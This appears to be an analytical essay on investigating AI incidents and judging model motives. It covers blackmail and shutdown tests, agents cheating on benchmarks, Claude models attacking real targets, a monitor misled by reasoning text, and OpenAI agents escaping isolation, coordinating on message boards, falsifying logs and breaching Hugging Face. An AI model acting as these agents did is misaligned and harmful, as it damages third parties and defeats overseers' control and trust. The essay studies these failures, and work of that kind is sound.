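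That last possibility seems the most serious, because models sometimes break rules openly. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, programming tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. The model cheated in 83 of 120 runs by rewriting its solution to pass the faulty test. In 70 of those 83, it clearly explained the conflict and asked the team to correct the test. Such a model would pass a test for concealment even though it knew it had departed from the specification. Kimi K2 Thinking's remark that its approach was more proper than the user's also suggests it had noticed that the two differed.

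The finding of laziness is better supported because it is based on what the researchers observed when they changed the workload. It is also useful even without knowing whether the model was misaligned. A company using this model should expect more shortcuts on long and tedious jobs, so it could divide those jobs into smaller ones or check them more carefully.

### Alarming readings that gave way

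The essay lists ten cases in which closer study pointed to a more innocent explanation for worrying behaviour. Some of these explanations have better evidence than others.

In the best-known kind of test, a model blackmails someone to avoid being deleted, which looks like self-preservation. Hopman and colleagues, whose work the essay summarises, noticed that the prompt also told the model to consider how its situation affected its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When they removed that instruction, the blackmail rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86% to 18%. The essay also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in a model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed someone.

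One instruction accounted for most of the blackmail in that test, but it cannot explain the 18% of runs in which blackmail occurred without it. Nor does the result show that the blackmail it prompted was a mistake, since a model can respond to a nudge even when it has identified blackmail as unwanted. Companies also give real agents goals. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal to the prompt sharply increased how often four models pursued an objective covertly, to between 74% and 81%. The blackmail experiment is therefore good evidence against an instinct for survival and weaker evidence that the behaviour was harmless. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in its original blackmail tests.

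The innocent explanation is stronger for a test in which models solving maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the models were confused about which task took priority. When the researchers added one clear sentence telling them to put the shutdown first, the behaviour disappeared. If the models had been acting to avoid being switched off, that instruction should have been less effective. A confused model can still disable a safety control, however.

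A third case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. Testers put fake defamatory stories about Anthropic into the model's web search results, and the model made up other results instead of reporting them. It appeared to be lying to protect its maker. Anthropic studied the case more closely and found that the model had taken the stories for a prompt injection attack, which it had been trained to ignore. That explanation is plausible, but it came from the company with the most to gain from it. Even if it is correct, the user would still have received invented search results.

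The essay argues that closer investigation has mostly turned up benign explanations. Its ten examples were chosen to support that point, so they cannot show how often benign explanations are right, and at least one is open to doubt. Kimi K2 Thinking had to write instructions that would improve an older model's general maths ability, and it often copied in answers from the practice problems. It stopped when the test software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The essay attributes the copying to poor judgement, but a model that was cheating on purpose might also stop if it had to report on its cheating every turn.

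### Why the answer may stay uncertain

Many motives can produce the same behaviour, possibly including some that people would not think of. It may not even make sense to credit a model with a single motive. The essay suggests that one part of a model may drive an action while another part represents a negative judgement of it. For now, it counts something as a motive if it is a simple factor that helps explain the model's behaviour in many different situations. By that standard, Kimi's laziness would need to appear in other tedious jobs to count as a general trait.

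Another problem with staged tests is that a model may realise it is in one. Aditya and Gerson distinguish noticing that a setting feels artificial from working out what the test measures, because only the second gives a model a clear way to game the result. In their email experiment, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not it mentioned a possible test. According to their essay, Lindner and colleagues found Gemini models that recognised a test for a particular bad action and then deliberately took that action. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* warns that the public can easily misread alarming results from such tests, which put models under unusual pressure on purpose.

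Real incidents avoid some of this artificiality but are harder to repeat. Even if investigators have the full transcript and a copy of the files, the agent may have used live websites that have since changed. A language model can imitate the missing services, but the agent might respond differently to an imperfect imitation. Repeating an incident also takes a lot of labour, so a company can do it only for its most suspicious cases, and only if its monitors do not raise so many false alarms that those cases are hard to find.

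Changing the prompt can also mislead investigators, who may remove one mention of a goal but leave another, or accidentally change something else. The essay therefore advises drawing only weak conclusions from a failed prediction, unless there is good reason to think the test would have detected the motive. This advice is sensible, but it makes misalignment hard to rule out as well as to prove.

A model's reasoning text may omit what matters, because training that penalises reasoning about cheating can teach a model to hide it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for letting its training act on the reasoning text more than once. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) notes that recent incidents have left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs, but recommends that investigators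 treat everything an agent writes as untrusted. Agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified some of their transcripts.

Asking the model what it would do is no more reliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* also presented models with written dilemmas. Kimi K3 did not choose a shortcut in any of 200 dilemmas, yet it cheated in 69% of the actual programming tasks. Across the seven models in the study, stated willingness to take shortcuts was not significantly related to cheating.

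### A real warning explained away

Investigators can also accept an innocent explanation too easily. According to the essay, observers will be sceptical of misalignment claims, partly because of past sensationalism, and a capable misaligned model would probably act where it had plausible deniability. Anthropic made this kind of error in the summer of 2026, though there was no sign that the model had planned it.

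On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models' chains of thought repeatedly described the targets that way.

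By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Anthropic was most worried by a case in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, probably a security company's scanner, leaked login credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

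Anthropic first tested whether the model could tell that it was on the real internet. Researchers showed the responses it had received during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of these responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

The investigators then restarted the incident from just before the model committed to uploading the package, and gave it stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. If the belief that it was in a simulation had been driving its behaviour, the attacks should have become much rarer, but the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the new evidence.

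Stating bluntly that the host was live on the public internet worked better. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The timing of a warning also mattered. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model kept going partly because it had already started.

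The same experiments pointed to a different cause for Claude Opus 4.7, which had downloaded user data from a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. This model recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. In unmodified reruns, it continued to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time, and extra evidence that the company was real barely changed that rate. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Clearer limits on authorisation might have prevented this incident. Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, had explained away most of the warning signs it met.

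Anthropic calls the behaviour misalignment and attributes it to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest. Tools that examine the model's internal activity suggested that it might have had doubts it did not write down, but the company considers those results inconclusive. The case therefore doesn't fit either of the essay's definitions neatly. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar middle ground, in which something like subconscious drives and motivated reasoning produce bad behaviour without a coherent plan, and still considers it a serious danger. Investigators choosing a remedy may find it more useful to learn what makes the model stop than to decide whether it knew it was being dishonest.

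The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning repeatedly mentioned a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When researchers removed the chain of thought and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. A company could have one reviewer read a transcript with the reasoning and another read it without.

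Anthropic said it limited its first analysis to disclose the incidents quickly. But it didn't need to make the claim about belief to do that. In July the company could have reported that the models had repeatedly called their surroundings a simulation, and that nobody had yet tested whether this explained their actions. The NTSB treated the Uber operator's statement about her phones the same way.

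The September account also has limits. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results, and most reruns started partway through an attack, so the model may simply have continued the existing pattern. The company also rebuilt the scenario from the beginning as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of those runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that their environment was fake.

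### METR's proposal for outside investigations

Anthropic was investigating its own product, as developers usually do. METR's *Updates* page lists a 28 July 2026 proposal for how independent researchers could investigate serious incidents. METR had already documented 44 cases across the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly.

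One group of questions in the proposal concerns the agent's behaviour. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards switched on, and how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident. They would look for attempts to deceive people and for cooperation between copies of a model. They would also ask whether the agent would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances, which they could not determine from records of the incident alone.

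METR also wants to know whether particular training runs rewarded the misbehaviour, whether it emerged suddenly during training, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address its causes. Training a model to avoid one exact situation could leave the underlying tendency in place.

Answering these questions takes more access than outsiders usually get. Investigators would run the models, read transcripts, interview staff, and use automated classifiers to find out how often similar behaviour had occurred in the training data. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggests ablation experiments, which are counterfactual tests applied to training instead of to a prompt. Researchers remove part of the training data and check whether the behaviour changes.

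Anthropic's study includes a similar experiment. While developing Claude Mythos 5, the company dropped some training exercises meant to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. After the incidents, researchers resumed training from a version saved midway through, using a wider set of these exercises. The retrained model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks that dropping the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the problem, but it has not found a single root cause. Starting from a saved version avoids repeating all of the training, which would be very expensive for a large model.

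Anthropic's experience fits METR's distinction between quick, narrow investigations that supply basic facts and full inquiries that last weeks or months. The company could report which systems its models had entered before it had tested why they did so. It published the results of its experiments within six weeks of the July disclosure, though the question about training was still open. METR's separate investigation of the Anthropic incidents has an initial term of eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. At OpenAI, Greenblatt and two METR staff members conducted a much shorter inquiry in August.

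Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as employees throughout development. It argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier.

Even an independent team with access to every transcript could misjudge a model's motives. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Testing investigators on models whose hidden behaviours are already known can show how often they make such mistakes. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such tests in *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and does not admit to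 it when asked directly.

The essay suggests a harder test, in which investigators must distinguish two models that take the same action for different reasons. The researchers tried a rough version with a payment to a friend. They gave one model a hidden task of sending the money to an address one letter different from the friend's. The other model paid the friend honestly, and the researchers then edited its record so the wrong address appeared everywhere. Both records end with money going to the wrong address, much as the furniture maker's did. Good investigators should accuse only the first model.

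## What did each stage of the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation establish?

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The break-in had ended a week earlier, and the first signs of trouble were about ten weeks old. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which it must use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking software. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

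The public learned of these events out of order. Hugging Face described the break-in first, and OpenAI did not disclose the warnings it had missed until August.

### The warnings from May to July

OpenAI described the early signals in a technical report of 26 August. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the same service asking others to upload a missing file it needed. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time, but the leaders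 of OpenAI's incident response still did not know about the message board in early July.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

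The responders had attributed the activity correctly. OpenAI's report gives no reason for their advice, but the attribution may have reassured them, since a model taking a hacking test is supposed to run scans. The attribution did not explain why agents that should have been working alone were exchanging messages, or what else they could now reach. Agents had gained administrator rights over the package service the day before, and OpenAI did not discover this for another eight days.

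The agents' heavy traffic crashed the service late on 4 July, and responders investigating the outage the next day discovered the compromise. They took the service offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July they switched to a clean replacement and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

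This second inquiry established how the agents had become administrators, and the responders fixed the flaw that had allowed it. The responders still didn't know why agents kept attacking the service, so they had little basis for judging whether the agents would look for another flaw. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

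Some of the missing evidence already existed. Greenblatt and two METR researchers later read the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights in June. In its reasoning, the agent describes other agents making a bulletin board and trying to help one another. Anyone who had read the transcript on 5 July would have known the problem was larger than one faulty component. Keeping the tests off for another week would have delayed OpenAI's research, but it would have worked whatever the agents' reasons were.

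### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and told the public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and had moved through several internal systems "over a weekend". By then, the company had been able to fix the vulnerability, begin replacing credentials and report the break-in to law enforcement, all without a suspect. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

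Hugging Face said it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested that the attacker had either bypassed the restrictions on a hosted model or used a freely downloadable model that had none, and reasoned that no usage policy had bound the attacker in either case. It had not considered that a developer might have lost control of its own test. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automatically written entry in its incident monitor, was more careful and attributed the harm to the system's "malfunction or misuse".

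On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual use of credentials inside its own research systems, where agents were still active and had just taken over a research cluster. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face while investigating this activity, which had played no part in the attack.

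On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It added that its investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. Because these matches came from the two companies' separate records, the attribution was strong within a day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls the discovery through already cancelled credentials his favourite detail of the case.

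OpenAI then contained the agents far more broadly than it had in early July. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut its research environment off from the package service. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of research models, though on 29 July OpenAI found another version still in use. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

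### The announcement and its corrections

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, one day after linking its models to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help other defenders. It identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed, more capable one. It also gave a motive, writing that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

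Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The next day OpenAI added the first of several dated updates to its announcement. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using message boards since May and had kept attacking its own systems after losing access to Hugging Face. The table lists factual claims that changed between July and the end of August.

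| Earlier account | Later account | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July: the intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend | 27 July: about two and a half days inside Hugging Face, as part of activity from 9 to 13 July | Refined |
| 16 July: the intruder directed the attack through unnamed public services | 27 and 28 July: it had first taken over a test environment hosted by another company, and OpenAI's agents had used four accounts on four outside services | Refined |
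| 21 July: the more capable model was "pre-release" | 28 July: it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | Contradicted |
| 21 July: the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" | 26 August: agents had been getting out through a shared service since May | Contradicted |
| Late July: at least a week passed between the first trouble and OpenAI's realisation (The Decoder) | 26 August: about ten weeks passed | Refined |
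| July: "an AI agent" broke in | 26 August: about 700 agents took part | Contradicted |

The figure of two and a half days comes from a summary quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. In the same summary, Hugging Face counts about 17,600 actions, which it recovered from the agents' logs in the test environment they had taken over. Hugging Face could describe in great detail what the intruder did there, but it needed OpenAI's transcripts to count the agents involved. When that count came out, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) described the attack as much larger than previously believed.

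In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting, but that changing a claim silently would be. OpenAI did well by this standard because it put dated updates above its announcement and left the original wording below, so readers can still see what it believed on 21 July.

The vague description of the second model caused some confusion. An early commentary, Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, discussed it as GPT-6. OpenAI replied on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The reply was true but narrow, and the technical report later disclosed that a separate research model, from the same family as OpenAI's next release, Astra, had regained administrator rights over OpenAI's own package service on 19 July.

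### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI's technical report appeared on the same day as an independent one by Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. The three had agreed to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. They began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and for 15 and 16 August.

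By the end of these six days, they had reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for missing transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages.

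The researchers corrected at least one mistake through the extra visits. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had helped organise much of the work.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They checked samples by hand, but the AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had lied about a harmful code change. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying to them, but could not rule this out. Its anecdotes and judgements about motive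 therefore deserve more caution than the size of the message board, which the researchers could measure directly.

OpenAI set the terms of the inquiry in several ways:

- It chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.
- It agreed on seven questions with the researchers, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI asked for one of them, on whether the benchmark had contributed.
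- The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had investigated.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts from the models' reasoning. The researchers could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where the report noted it.

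Greenblatt and the METR researchers took no payment, though they accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had asked the researchers to examine only the days when many of the key events took place. Senator Blumenthal's office complained that the company had dictated the terms. In their report, the researchers described OpenAI as very forthcoming, saying it had given them unredacted transcripts and let them return until the data was nearly complete. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

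OpenAI's influence does not seem to have softened the findings much. The report describes 700 agents attacking another company and contradicts OpenAI's July announcement about motive, even though OpenAI had the right to redact it. The criticism of the scope is harder to answer, because the seven questions did not cover the decision to let the run continue, even though the alert of 27 June fell within the chosen dates. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The public has only OpenAI's account of the most consequential human decisions in the case.

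The researchers also had no access to the research model that had done most of the work. OpenAI had encrypted it after the attack and told them its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it meant the outside team could not restart the incident with one condition changed, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5. Their account of the agents' motives depends on what the agents wrote and did, including transcripts that some agents had partly falsified.

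Neither report can fully serve as a check on the other. The outside team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its claims. The reports differ on at least one detail. OpenAI counted fourteen working Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on 10 July, while the outside report mentions two.

### What were the agents looking for?

In July, OpenAI said the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. But the outside researchers later found that the reason the agents most often gave in their reasoning was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

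The order of events supports this. According to Greenblatt, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task within four hours, days before they attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. If they had wanted only the flag, they could have stopped there. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many of their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they looked for ways to make a cheat appear legitimate, and hoped that Hugging Face's files would reveal more about the scorer.

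The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check how an agent had found its flag, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

The July explanation was therefore partly right. The agents were cheating on a test, some of them looked for answers to particular tasks, and there is no sign that they wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. But "all evidence suggests" was too strong for a claim made a day after OpenAI connected its models to the attack. OpenAI had still not fully settled the question in August. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls looking up solutions online "a primary driver", but also acknowledges that many agents that already had the correct flag continued the attack because of the scorer.

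A second explanation from July held up less well. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", citing Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who had noticed that the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira's observation may well be accurate, but it does not show what the agents understood. In the reasoning that OpenAI published in August, one agent says that the group is attacking a third party with a leaked token and adds, "This is arguably unauthorized." Another calls the activity "clearly unethical" and declines to take part.

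Refusals like that were unusual. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 ever used the board. The 90% figure comes from agents that had already spent hours among others that were cheating, so it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave alone.

Much of this was misalignment by the definitions in the previous section, since the agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. Some cases were less clear. In one, an agent paused because it correctly thought it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued because it mistakenly believed the other agent could give it permission.

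### Four explanations of the cause

In its August reports, OpenAI put much of the blame on impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

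This is strong evidence that the agents that looked for help were the ones without a legitimate solution. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. An agent with an impossible task probably also works longest, so these figures cannot separate the effects of task and time. Rerunning the benchmark without the unsolved tasks, and with equal limits on reasoning, would be a fairer test.

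The second explanation is that training had rewarded this kind of conduct. Soon after the announcement, the newsletter writer thezvi argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better safeguards would not be enough and that developers had to fix the training pipeline. Little public evidence supported this explanation at the time, but OpenAI found some when it reviewed past training. In one case, it had asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward.

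Such probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication. OpenAI concluded that rewarding this behaviour "may have contributed", which is about as much as the evidence supports. The rising rate shows that the model learned to do these things in training, but testing whether it would have left Hugging Face alone if OpenAI had caught those cases would take the kind of retraining experiment that METR has proposed.

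Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, offers a third explanation: ordinary bad security. OpenAI isolated the agents from one another but let them all use one component with network access. Security engineers have known for decades that attackers eventually escape isolated environments, so they add further barriers and monitoring. On this view, explaining the incident doesn't require knowing what the agents wanted, because OpenAI had given a target to a model trained to attack software.

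The technical report supports the facts behind this criticism. The agents shared the package service and a single set of credentials for it. Horatau's explanation also leads to the fastest repairs, since a company can redesign a network without understanding a model. But the models' behaviour mattered too. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks surrounding systems while taking ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. This is a kind of counterfactual test, although the experiments cover only one benchmark and OpenAI calls some of them preliminary.

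The fourth explanation concerns the people who received the warnings. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the signs that OpenAI missed, and OpenAI acknowledged that weaknesses in its response and escalation had contributed. It has since adopted a stricter rule that responders should pause the activity when one of its new monitors raises a most severe alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so this rule would have favoured stopping the run if OpenAI had given the alert that severity rating.

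OpenAI also claims that its current monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the company had improved those monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the incident is an easier test of them than the next one will be. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

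Better isolation might have kept the agents inside OpenAI's network regardless of their training. Agents that stopped when a task proved impossible might never have tried to get past the isolation. An earlier halt might have prevented the attack despite both weaknesses. The evidence does not justify choosing one of these as the root cause, and by late August OpenAI had stopped trying to choose one.

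### What emerged in September

In early September, reports about the German wiki that agents had used as a message board raised new questions about the warnings in May. According to SecurityWeek, the wiki activity had apparently also begun in May and went unnoticed for three months. OpenAI replied that it had treated this activity differently from the Hugging Face attack. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had filed it under research rather than security, as another example of misalignment it had already documented.

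OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and usually described it in research publications. By contrast, the company handled the attack on Hugging Face through its normal security process and disclosed it the day after discovering its own role. This may help explain why the sightings in late May never reached the people in charge of incident response. A research team that saw agents leaving each other notes could have regarded the notes as an interesting result rather than something to report.

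Later that month, OpenAI revised its overall explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The company wrote that it had first seen the attack mainly as a security issue but now saw it as the work of models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This changes what OpenAI has to look for, because a search for security breaches would miss agents that only fill someone's website with messages, behavior it now calls "agent spam".

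The wider search found much more than OpenAI had reported in late July, when it described a small number of cases in which its models used exposed credentials on other services. By late September it had notified dozens of outside parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the second comes from a broader review of activity during training and testing and includes sites that agents had only disrupted. OpenAI had still found nothing else as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, consistent with its July statement.

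On 25 September OpenAI added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services before its new safeguards were in place. It had also removed user images from hosting sites. In August it had said that the Hugging Face incident had not affected customer data. That assurance covered only that incident, but customers could easily have thought it covered everything the agents had done. By 25 September legislators and state officials had opened inquiries, and OpenAI expected its review of past activity to take much longer.

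## When were early explanations wrong, and what did the errors cost?

The August reports corrected OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive after about five weeks. Other organisations have taken longer to replace a wrong explanation, and at least one kept its explanation after learning that it was wrong. The table compares four cases that became well known because the first explanation later changed, so they cannot show how often early explanations are wrong.

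| | Tesla crash in Spring, Texas | Microsoft's stolen signing key | Decline in Claude's answers | Strike on a school in Minab, Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | Nobody was driving (police, April 2021) | Attackers probably found the key in a crash dump (Microsoft, September 2023) | Anthropic was weakening its models to save money (some users, 2025) | AI caused the targeting error (critics, March 2026) |
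| Its evidence | The driver's seat was empty after the crash | A theory that this was technically possible | Worse answers at irregular times | Reports that the US military was using AI for targeting |
| Later finding | The driver was in his seat and moved afterwards | Microsoft does not know how the attackers got the key | Three overlapping bugs, according to Anthropic | Outdated data, missed warnings and too much trust in an AI tool, according to unnamed officials |
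| Time to correction | 6 months; 22 months for the final report | 6 months | 6 weeks from the first bug to the full account | 11 days for the outdated data; over 6 months for the role of AI |
| Consequence | Public attention went to Tesla's software instead of drink and speed | Customers relied on an unsupported account | Users lost trust in the company | People argued over whether to blame humans or AI, when both had contributed |

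### The empty driver's seat

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, killing both men in it. Shepardson and Jin reported for Reuters that local police soon said they believed nobody had been in the driver's seat, which raised questions about Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

The final report, quoted in Fox Business' *Driver in mysterious Texas Tesla crash apparently moved to rear seat*, confirms the police's observation that the driver's seat was vacant and the driver was in the left rear seat. But the police wrongly assumed that he had been there when the car crashed.

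Tesla objected within ten days. *Tesla Says Texas Crash Likely Had Someone In The Driver's Seat* (Ruffo, 2021) reports that a Tesla vice president cited the bent steering wheel as a sign that somebody had been sitting behind it. Tesla had an obvious interest in saying so, but it was right that someone had been in the driver's seat.

In its preliminary report of 10 May, the NTSB (2021) warned readers not to draw conclusions about the cause, but the facts it published already counted against the first explanation. A home security camera had recorded the owner getting into the driver's seat, and the car traveled only about 550 feet. Autopilot needs both adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, and investigators testing a similar car at the crash site could not turn on automatic steering.

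By October, the NTSB (2021) had examined the steering wheel and the car's data recorder. It reported that both front seats had been occupied, that an impact had damaged the wheel and that the car had reached 67 miles an hour. According to CBS News, the final report explained that Autopilot could not have worked on that street because there were no lane lines. Cruise control could have worked there, but only up to 30 miles an hour.

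The NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, came out in February 2023. It gives the probable cause as the driver's speeding and failure to control the car, due to alcohol combined with two sedating antihistamines. Its lessons are about impaired driving, speeding and instructions for putting out battery fires. Coverage that focused on Autopilot helped little with any of these, although there is no evidence that it delayed a safety measure.

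The police could have avoided the error by reporting only that the driver's seat was empty when they reached the car. That would have left open whether nobody had been driving or the driver had moved.

### A theory presented as a likely cause

In the summer of 2023, attackers working for the Chinese government read the emails of senior American officials. They had obtained a secret signing key that Microsoft's systems use to certify that logins are genuine, so they could forge their own. On 6 September, Microsoft wrote that the attackers had most probably taken the key from a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails.

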